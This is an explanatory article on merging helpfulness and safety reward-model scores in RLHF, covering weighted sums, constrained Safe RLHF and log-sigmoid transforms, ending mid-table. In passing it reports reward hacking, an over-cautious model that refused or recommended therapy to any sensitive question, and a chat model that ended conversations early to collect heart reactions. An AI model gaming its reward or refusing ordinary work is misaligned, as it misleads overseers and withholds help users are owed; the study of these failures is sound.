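# Combining helpfulness and safety reward models through transformed scores

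## What the two reward models score and how the scores steer training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people will choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for one property of the response. A training algorithm then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores.

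Developers of chat assistants usually care about at least two properties. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked. Safety, which many papers call harmlessness, is whether the response avoids causing or assisting harm. A developer who trains one reward model for each property gets two scores per response, r_h for helpfulness and r_s for safety, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward. The developer therefore has to choose a formula that combines the scores, and this formula largely determines what the trained model does when the most helpful answer is unsafe.

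### From comparisons to scores

The reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected these pairs for its open chat model. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, chose one, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines because the two judgments can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total.

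A pair ranks two responses, whereas a reward model has to put a number on one response at a time. The Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

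The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4.6 gives 0.99. The inverse function, the logit log(p / (1 − p)), turns a probability back into a difference of scores. A Bradley-Terry reward model outputs an unbounded number, called the raw score, which is on the logit scale.

To build such a model, developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one number, and train it on the pairs. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

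−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying the sigmoid. The margin was larger for pairs that annotators had marked as clearly different, so that strong preferences would produce wide gaps. Lambert (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind in the current edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dated September 2026.

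This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, which causes much of the trouble in merging scores. Adding any quantity C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x doesn't change the loss, even if the quantity differs from prompt to prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data identify the reward model only up to such a function of the prompt. Suppose a safety model gives responses to a cooking question scores around 6 and responses to a question about explosives scores around −1. Lowering the first group by 7 and raising the second by 7 would swap the two levels without changing the loss. A raw score therefore has no built-in zero at which a response becomes acceptable, and a 3 on one prompt need not be as good as a 3 on another.

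In practice, the absolute levels of the scores are not pure noise, since similar prompts tend to get similar values. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate single answers on a seven-point scale and found that their reward scores tracked the ratings well, even though the models had learned only from pairs of answers. This gives some support for comparing a score with a fixed cutoff, as Llama 2's merging rule does, but the finding covers only two reward models, and the loss does not guarantee that it holds for others.

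The score differences are more reliable, at least for responses like those in the training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared score differences with how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness data matched the sigmoid curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. The match was worse among high-scoring responses, which are the kind reinforcement learning trains the model to produce.

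### From scores to a changed model

Training starts from a base model, which here means the language model as it stands before reinforcement learning. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the same probability under the model in training. The usual objective is to maximise, averaged over prompts,

(expected reward under π) − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

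The second term is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π₀) over responses drawn from the trained model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The weight γ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

Developers accept this trade-off because a reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimizes the reward model's score too hard, it produces responses that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and tracked the scores from both. The scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores rose above the second's.

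The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and treat each probability π(y) as a free variable, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, the derivative of the objective must be the same for every response, so r(x, y) − γ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) equals some constant. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / γ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal trained model takes the base model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/γ), and rescales.

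For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so a difference in reward becomes a ratio of probabilities. Wang and colleagues consider two responses, one that beats a reference response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. On the logit scale, they score 4.60 and 6.91 above the reference, a difference of 2.31. With γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by exp(2.31), or about 10, even though few readers would notice the difference in quality and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The factor falls to about 3.2 at γ = 2 and rises to about eleven billion at γ = 0.1.

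The formula also shows when the unidentified constant C(x) causes problems. If the reward is a raw score or a sum of raw scores, adding C(x) multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(C(x)/γ), which cancels when the weights are divided by Z(x). If the developer first applies a non-linear function to the score or compares it with a fixed threshold, the constant no longer cancels and can change which responses training makes more likely. The developer therefore has to account for C(x) before transforming the scores.

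Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, and the penalty sometimes has almost no effect. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001. Since the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have done without it. They also used the raw score directly as the reward, but acknowledged that they had no good reason to do so beyond precedent. In a footnote, they suggested that it may be better to penalise bad behaviour more strongly, which is close to the idea that Wang and colleagues developed two years later.

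Three ways of using the reward come up repeatedly in this literature:

- Best-of-k draws k responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. A developer can serve that response to the user or, as Touvron and colleagues did under the name of rejection sampling, fine-tune the model on the winners.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the better ones likelier, with a limit on how far one update can go. Llama 2's later versions applied PPO on top of rejection sampling.
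- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and credits each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's spread.

Best-of-k uses only the order of the rewards, so with a single reward model, applying any increasing function to the score leaves the selected response unchanged. PPO also uses the sizes of the rewards, so transforming the score can change the result even with one model. With two reward models, the order depends on how the developer combines their scores, so the combining rule can also change which response best-of-k selects.

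### Why developers train two models

Bai and colleagues avoided having to combine scores by using a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety. They collected the two kinds of data separately. In one task crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. They then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points. Models trained on only one kind of data had accuracy "significantly worse than chance" on test pairs of the other kind. This means they tended to rank those pairs in reverse, which makes sense for requests such as help with planning a bank robbery, where the most helpful response is also the most harmful. Training on mixed data largely fixed this, and the larger models, up to 52 billion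 parameters, were more accurate on both kinds of pair and less sensitive to the proportions.

Earlier in the project, reinforcement learning produced many models that gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by flatly refusing, which is much easier to learn than being useful. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

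Touvron and colleagues give this tension as their reason for training two reward models. They argue that a single model has to learn both which response is better and whether the prompt is an attack or an honest request, while two models split the work. Separate models also let the developer change the balance between helpfulness and safety just by changing the formula that combines the scores. In a single model trained on mixed data, the proportions of the data fix that balance, so changing it means training the reward model again.

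Both of Llama 2's reward models started from the same kind of chat model checkpoint, so that neither would lack information the chat model had learned. The safety model was trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and the helpfulness model's training data also included safety pairs. Their accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent, was as follows.

| | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, "significantly better" | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, "significantly better" |
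|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

Each model does better than the other on its own type of pair, but the safety model trails by 7 points on helpfulness pairs, while the helpfulness model trails by only 1.7 points on safety pairs. Unlike Anthropic's single-property models, both stay above chance on the other's pairs, probably because they share training data. The overall figures look low partly because so many pairs are near-ties. Only 18% of the safety pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, so the safety model learned mostly from preferences between two safe or two unsafe responses. The table suggests that using two models helps but doesn't establish it, since it does not include a single model trained on all of Meta's data.

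*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) makes that comparison on a much smaller scale. It trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data: six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, each trained on helpfulness pairs, harmlessness pairs or both, with three random seeds. On XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal, the harmlessness models ranked the responses correctly 99% of the time and the helpfulness models 12%. On XSTest prompts that merely sound dangerous and deserve an answer, the harmlessness models scored 6% and the helpfulness models 91%. The mixed models scored 86% on the first group and 64% on the second, a far more usable combination. On average across the published task scores, though, the mixed models fall about ten points below the harmlessness models on safety tasks and only about one point below the helpfulness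 models on helpfulness tasks.

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause in the networks' neurons. For each kind of data, they set the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation to zero. A harmlessness model lost 12 points on safety tasks without its harmlessness neurons and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. Removing the helpfulness neurons from a helpfulness model lowered its results on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised those on safety tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as evidence that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other. However, part of the gain may come simply from damaging the model. A model that ranks dangerous requests correctly 0.2% of the time can hardly get worse, and almost any damage that pulls its scores together will raise its accuracy towards chance.

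Tanwar and Atanasova's test of the shared neurons provides stronger evidence. The two objectives shared about half of their important neurons, compared with 30% for random draws. Zeroing the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing those particular to one objective lowered them by about a point at most. They also copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. On safety tasks, the two sets of activations tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks there was almost no effect, with a score of −0.04 compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

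In small models, the two objectives seem to compete for the same neurons, at least where safety is involved. It is still unclear whether they also do so in reward models as large as those companies train. Tanwar and Atanasova leave larger models to future work, but Anthropic's 2022 results give a reason to expect a weaker effect there, since mixing reduced performance less as models grew.

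## Why a weighted sum of raw scores lets safety be traded away

The simplest way to merge the scores of two reward models is to take a weighted average:

R = w · r_h + (1 − w) · r_s, with w between 0 and 1.

The formula has one number to tune, w. A high w favours helpfulness and a low w favours safety. The unidentified constant C(x) cancels in training, as with any sum of raw scores. For the same reason, replacing the raw scores with the centred scores d_h and d_s leaves the trained model unchanged. Centred scores are easier to interpret because their sigmoids, p_h and p_s, are the probabilities that the response beats its helpfulness reference and its safety reference.

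### A constant exchange rate

If the safety score falls by one unit, the helpfulness score has to rise by (1 − w)/w units to keep R the same. This ratio is 1 at w = 0.5 and 9 at w = 0.1. It depends only on w, so it is the same for a very safe response and a dangerous one. At equal weights, one extra unit of helpfulness makes up for a fall in d_s from 3 to 2, which lowers the probability of beating the safety reference from 95% to 88%. It also makes up for a fall from 0 to −1, which lowers that probability from 50% to 27%. If the reference marks what counts as safe enough, the second fall matters much more than the first, but the weighted sum subtracts the same amount for both.

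Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses and two properties. The first response beats the reference on each property with probability 0.9. The second beats it with probability 0.99 on one property and 0.45 on the other. In the table, the second response's weaker property is safety, and a third, over-cautious response has the same two probabilities swapped.

| Response | p_h | p_s | d_h | d_s | d_h + d_s |
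|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Unsafe | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.60 | −0.20 | 4.39 |
| Over-cautious | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 4.60 | 4.39 |

The sums are exactly equal, because adding logits multiplies odds. The balanced response has odds of 9 to 1 on each property, which multiply to 81. The unsafe one has odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 11, which also multiply to 81. Training on the sum therefore leaves the relative probability of these responses where the base model had it. (With log-sigmoid scores, the subject of the next section, training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.)

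Even if the unsafe response beats its safety reference only 10% of the time, its sum matches the balanced response's once it beats its helpfulness reference 99.86% of the time. At 99.9% its sum is higher, and with γ = 0.1, training on the sum multiplies its probability relative to the balanced response by about 23. The gap between 99% and 99.9% is hard to notice or measure, so a small error at the top of the helpfulness range can outweigh an obvious safety failure.

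### Why tuning the weight does not help

Lowering w can make the unsafe response lose, but no value of w puts the balanced response alone in first place. At w = 0.4, the balanced response scores 2.20 and the unsafe one 1.72, but the over-cautious one scores 2.68. At w = 0.6 the unsafe response wins, and at w = 0.5 all three tie. If the balanced response were slightly weaker, beating each reference 89% of the time, it would lose to at least one of the other two at every w. A developer using best-of-k on these three responses would then never get the balanced one, whatever weight they chose.

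A very low w makes unsafe trades rare, but it lets a small gain in safety outweigh a large loss of helpfulness. At w = 0.1, one unit of safety is worth nine units of helpfulness. Raising d_s from 3 to 4 therefore offsets a fall in d_h from 4.5 to −4.5. The probability of beating the safety reference rises only from 95% to 98%, while the probability of beating the helpfulness reference falls from 99% to 1%. Training on this sum encourages the model to refuse or hedge even on harmless prompts.

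The chosen w may also differ a lot from the weight in effect. Suppose that, across the responses to a prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and safety scores a standard deviation of 1. At w = 0.5, a response one standard deviation better on helpfulness gains 1.5 in reward, while one that is a standard deviation better on safety gains 0.5. Helpfulness has three quarters of the influence. With standard deviations s_h and s_s, its weight in effect is

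w · s_h / (w · s_h + (1 − w) · s_s),

so the developer would need w = 0.25 to give the two properties equal influence.

A score's spread depends partly on factors unrelated to how much the property matters. A reward model trained with a large margin, like Llama 2's, tends to spread its scores more widely. The spread also varies from prompt to prompt and usually shrinks as training makes the responses more alike. A weight tuned for one pair of reward models may therefore work badly for another pair. Standardising each reward (covered in a later section) corrects for the difference in spread. Within a group of responses, however, helpfulness and safety still trade at a constant exchange rate, now measured in standard deviations.

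### The case for weighted sums

A good mathematical argument on the other side starts from the fact that a language model draws its responses at random, so a developer can judge it by its average scores. Suppose two models achieve different pairs of average scores for helpfulness and safety. A developer could send a fraction q of requests to the first model and the rest to the second. By varying q, the developer could achieve any pair of averages on the line segment between those two pairs, so the set of achievable pairs is convex.

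A pair of averages is efficient if no model can improve one average without lowering the other. The efficient pairs lie along the upper right edge of the set. Since the set is convex, a straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge with the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight w at which that pair has the highest weighted sum. Every efficient pair is therefore the best choice for some w, so using a weighted sum doesn't rule out any of them.

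Where the edge is straight, many pairs tie at the same w. The KL penalty breaks these ties because the KL divergence is a strictly convex function of the model's probabilities, so each w has exactly one best model. This argument holds for an ideal case that real networks only approximate.

The average weighted sum depends only on the average of each score, not on how the scores combine within each response. Suppose a model flips a coin to choose between the unsafe response and the over-cautious one. Its centred scores average 2.20 on both helpfulness and safety, the same as those of a model that always gives the balanced response, and higher than those of a model whose every response beats each reference 89% of the time. But its unsafe responses are more likely than not to fall short on safety, and its over-cautious ones on helpfulness. If the two judgements are independent, a response from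 the coin-flipping model beats both references 45% of the time, compared with 81% for the balanced response.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the developer wants. Averages may be fine for small faults that add up, such as a slightly rude tone. They are a poor guide to severe harm, because a very safe answer about cooking doesn't undo the harm of giving someone instructions for a bomb. A developer who wants every response to be both helpful and safe needs a reward that is high only when both are true, and a weighted sum can't provide that for any value of w.

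### Letting training set the weight

Some developers would rather set a limit on harm than choose a weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) designed a training method around such a limit. They trained a cost model alongside a helpfulness reward model. The cost model's score c rises with harm, so it corresponds to −r_s. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by harmfulness and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss used these labels to push scores below zero for safe responses and above zero for unsafe ones. The cost score therefore has a meaningful zero, unlike the score of a safety model trained only on ranked pairs.

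Dai and colleagues first wrote down the goal they wanted, which was to maximise average helpfulness while keeping c at or below zero for every response. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their training objective is

minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −E[r_h] + λ · (E[c] + d),

where E is the average over prompts and responses and d sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the model to raise r_h − λc. The second raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the average cost is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, estimates the average cost from a moving average and changes the logarithm of λ in proportion to the excess.

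*Safe RLHF-V* also divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, which makes the link to the weighted sum plain. With r_s = −c,

Subtracting a safety cost c from the helpfulness score r_h with a fixed penalty weight λ ≥ 0 is equivalent, up to scaling, to taking a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores. If the safety score is r_s = −c, then (r_h − λc) / (1 + λ) = w · r_h + (1 − w) · r_s, where w = 1 / (1 + λ). A gain of λ points in helpfulness therefore offsets a one-point drop in safety, however unsafe the response already is.

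A λ of 1 corresponds to w = 0.5 and a λ of 9 to w = 0.1. The constrained method is thus a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective in a similar form, as the average of r − λ(c − d), where d is the highest average cost allowed. At any point in training, one unit of cost cancels λ units of helpfulness for every response. If λ = 2, a response with a cost of 5 gets the same reward as a response with a cost of 0 that is 10 units less helpful, so an unsafe response can still get a higher reward than a safe one if it is helpful enough.

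The constraint changes little in the ideal case, since the convexity argument implies that the best model under an average limit is also the best model for some fixed w. The main advantage of the constraint is that the developer doesn't have to find that w by trial and error, and the weight can adjust as the model's responses change. Dai and colleagues applied their method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful. The researchers also report that the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did. That is plausible when training stops far short of the ideal solution, but it is only evidence that the method sets the weight better, not that it makes a different kind of trade.

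A limit on average cost also lets safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. In one of their experiments, nearly half of the starting model's responses were unsafe, but its average cost was already below the limit, so further training under that limit did not make it safer.

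Peng and colleagues replace c with max(c, 0), so that a very safe response earns no credit that could cancel an unsafe one. With this change, the number of unsafe responses fell during training. The exchange rate between safety and helpfulness is also no longer constant. Among safe responses, training rewards only helpfulness, while among unsafe ones each unit of cost still offsets λ units of helpfulness. A very helpful unsafe response can still score higher than a safe one when λ is moderate. However, because the average of max(c, 0) can't be negative, their formulation pushes λ up for as long as the model produces any unsafe responses.

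In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a different constraint, called Constrained PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as stopping the model from pushing each reward past the level at which that reward is still useful, while minimizing the KL divergence. A ceiling on helpfulness makes sense here because extremely high helpfulness scores can outweigh the penalty for unsafe content. But if the ceiling applies to the average score across responses, a single response's score can still exceed it and offset a poor safety score.

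Later work has mostly tried to make the safety limit firmer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a method called HC-RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the average constraint with one that holds with high confidence. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD comes closer to the per-response limit that Dai and colleagues originally wanted, because a few very safe responses can't offset a long tail of unsafe ones as easily as they can in an average.

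### How recent work sets its weights

Weighted sums were still in use in 2025 and 2026, but they differ in what they combine, and some avoid part of the problem.

In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) assign weights to safety rules but not to helpfulness. A language model rates each response from 0 to 1 on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. Rule k gets a weight proportional to exp(−H_k/τ), where H_k is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values, and τ is 2 by default. If one rule's entropy is 1 higher than another's, its weight is about 40% lower. They chose this weighting because high-entropy rules were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy on the combined data. The method,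 published as *ENCORE* in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, beat uniform and random weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

These weights measure how reliable a rule is, not how much a violation matters. Low entropy can also mean that a rule gives nearly every response the same rating because violations are rare. The weighted sum also still lets high ratings on some rules offset a violation of another. With ten roughly equally weighted rules, a response that follows nine perfectly and completely breaks the tenth scores about 0.9, the same as a response rated 0.9 on every rule.

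*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chat model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety, and the predicted chance that a user will react to the response with a heart emoji. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the heart reward. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each task counted in training. Unlike in the formula at the start of the section, no response received a weighted sum of the three scores. Training for one goal can still make the model worse at another because all the tasks update the same model.

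In a live test with at least a million prompts per model, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower heart weight and by 28% at the higher one. But in separate offline evaluations, the models' average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both models. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations early, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit this. For future work, however, they suggest optimising the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which is a step from a weighted sum towards requiring both scores to be high.

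Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train models that write out their reasoning before answering. On harmful prompts, the reward is

safe reasoning + α₁ · non-maliciousness + α₂ · consistency + α₃ · usefulness,

with every α equal to 1 by default and another language model grading each part. The exchange rates are constant here too, but the usefulness term does not reward compliance with the harmful request. It rewards a clear refusal with safe, constructive advice. Much of the conflict between helpfulness and safety goes away when "useful" has this meaning. Benign prompts get a separate reward for recognising that the request is harmless and answering it well.

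The experiments suggest that the other terms can't replace the non-maliciousness term. When Sun and colleagues removed that term from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, fell from 98.4 to 66.4. Adding the benign prompts and their reward cut the average rate of wrongful refusals from 48% to 22%, but lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1.

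*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights by query in a system that answers questions about images. To build the training data, GPT-4o rates each response from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, then chooses one of five pairs of weights to suit the query. The pairs range from helpfulness alone (1.0, 0.0) for harmless questions to harmlessness alone (0.0, 1.0) for explicitly dangerous requests. GPT-4o repeats the annotation five times, and a random adjustment shifts the weights depending on whether its ratings agree more on helpfulness or on harmlessness. A reward model then learns to predict the weighted score directly from the query and the response, and GRPO uses that prediction to train the system.

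At the extreme setting for dangerous requests, no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. A fixed w between 0 and 1 can't guarantee this. The protection depends on GPT-4o recognising the danger and on the reward model learning to do the same. In the middle of the range, helpfulness can again outweigh harm. Under the annotation guidelines, a very helpful but clearly harmful response gets 2 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, while a refusal without explanation gets −1 and 0. With equal weights, the harmful response scores 0 and the refusal scores −0.5. The harmful response scores lower than the refusal only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.4.

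On MM-SafetyBench, a test of resistance to attacks, the full Pragma-VL method reduced the attack success rate on one model from 49% to 32%. A version of Safe RLHF-V that used the same reward models reduced it to 43%. Pragma-VL also includes a preparatory stage that teaches the model to recognise risky images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing weights. Without the preparatory stage, Pragma-VL reduced the rate to 39%.

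## Adding log-sigmoid scores so that both properties must hold

Wang and colleagues began with the model they wanted and worked backwards to the reward that would produce it. The model should respond as the base model does, but only with responses that are good on every property. For helpfulness and safety, this leads to the reward

R = log σ(d_h) + log σ(d_s).

The derivation is short, and it shows what has to be true for the formula to do its job.

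### What counts as good

A raw score has no built-in zero, so "good" needs a definition. Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. For safety, the reference could be a stock refusal. Let G = 1 when a response is good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is

P(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)) = σ(d) = p,

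where r_ref(x) is the reference score. The unidentified constant C(x) raises r and r_ref by the same amount, so it cancels in d.

A reward model trained on yes-or-no labels needs no reference, because its output is already the logit of the probability that a response is good. A developer can therefore use a safety classifier's logit as d_s, where "good" means that an annotator would label the response safe.

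### From good responses to a reward

The aim is to sample from the base model conditional on G = 1. A developer could do this literally by drawing a response from the base model, asking a judge whether it beats the reference, and discarding it if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a response that survives has probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · p(x, y) / P(G = 1 | x),

where the denominator is the share of the base model's responses that are good.

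Suppose the base model gives three responses to a prompt with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The judge keeps 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.18 = 43% of the draws, and the three responses make up 23%, 35% and 42% of those. The best response's share has about doubled, but the worst one still appears because some judges prefer it to the reference.

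To control how strongly the model favours good responses, Wang and colleagues raise p to the power 1/γ:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(x, y)^(1/γ).

At γ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as keeping a response only if two independent judges both approve of it. The shares in the example become 8%, 29% and 63%. When Wang and colleagues trained on both properties, they used values of γ between about 0.014 and 0.11, which is equivalent to requiring approval from all of about 9 to 70 judges.

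The last step is to compare this target with the solution of the KL-penalised objective, π₀(y | x) · exp(R/γ) / Z(x). Since p^(1/γ) = exp(log p / γ), the two are the same if

R = log p = log σ(d).

Wang and colleagues prove in their paper's first theorem that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, training on the log-sigmoid of the centred score produces the target distribution in the ideal case.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already interpreted the KL-penalised solution as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and exp(R/γ) is the evidence. At γ = 1, the evidence from raw scores is exp(d), which equals p/(1 − p), the odds of beating the reference, and has no upper limit. With the log-sigmoid transform, the evidence is p, the probability of beating the reference, which can't exceed 1. Raising that probability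 from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the evidence by about 10 with raw scores, but by only 1.01 with the transform, or 1.09 at γ = 0.1.

Real training runs stop short of the ideal, and a proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows what they are approaching. For any model π, the objective at a given prompt equals

γ log Z(x) − γ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so improving the objective brings the model closer, in KL divergence, to the base model conditioned on good responses. In the example with γ = 1, Z(x) is 0.43, the share of draws that the judge keeps.

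The transform is steep for poor responses and nearly flat for good ones. Its slope is 1 − p, the probability that the response fails to beat the reference.

| Chance of beating the reference | Centred score d | log σ(d) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

### Requiring both properties

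With two properties, the target is the base model conditioned on a response being both helpful and safe. The response must beat one reference on helpfulness and another, possibly quite different, on safety. By the same argument as before, the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that it does both.

The two reward models supply p_h and p_s but not the joint probability, and in general many joint probabilities are consistent with the same p_h and p_s. Wang and colleagues therefore add an assumption. For a given prompt and response, they assume that the judgement on helpfulness is independent of the judgement on safety. The joint probability is then p_h · p_s, and its logarithm is

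R = log σ(d_h) + log σ(d_s).

Adding the log-sigmoid scores for helpfulness and safety gives the log-probability that a response has both properties, so a response scores well only if it is both helpful and safe. This is the paper's second theorem, and it extends to any number of properties by adding one log-sigmoid term for each.

The three responses that tied under the raw sum at equal weights now separate.

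| Response | p_h | p_s | log σ(d_h) | log σ(d_s) | R | p_h · p_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.211 | 0.810 |
| Unsafe | 0.99 | 0.45 | −0.010 | −0.799 | −0.809 | 0.4455 |
| Over-cautious | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.799 | −0.010 | −0.809 | 0.4455 |

With γ = 1, training multiplies the probability of the balanced response relative to either of the others by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. With γ = 0.1, the factor is about 395. Replacing the raw sum with the log-sigmoid sum has a larger effect on the response that beats its helpfulness reference 99.9% of the time but its safety reference only 10% of the time. At γ = 0.1, training on the raw sum multiplied that response's probability relative to the balanced one by 23, whereas training on the log-sigmoid sum divides it by about 1.2 billion.

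The independence assumption can also lead back to the raw sum, so it does not produce this result on its own. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on training image generators with several reward models, assumes that the scores are independent given the image and the text prompt. It then takes the ratio of the probability of top scores on every reward to the probability of bottom scores on every reward. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum with one term per reward. If each reward has only two levels, good and bad, each term is log(p/(1 − p)), which is the centred score.

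The raw sum d_h + d_s therefore measures how much more likely a response is to be good on both properties than bad on both. The balanced response and the unsafe one have the same ratio, 81. The two rules differ because the raw sum leaves out outcomes in which a response is good on one property and bad on the other, while the log-sigmoid sum counts them as failures.

### An exchange rate that depends on the response

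One more unit of d_h raises R by about 1 − p_h, and one more unit of d_s raises it by about 1 − p_s. For small changes, one unit of safety is therefore worth

(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_h)

units of helpfulness. Unlike the constant rate of a weighted sum, this rate depends on the chance of failing on each property, so the weaker property counts for more.

| d_h | d_s | Slope for helpfulness, 1 − p_h | Slope for safety, 1 − p_s | Helpfulness units per unit of safety |
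|---|---|---|---|---|
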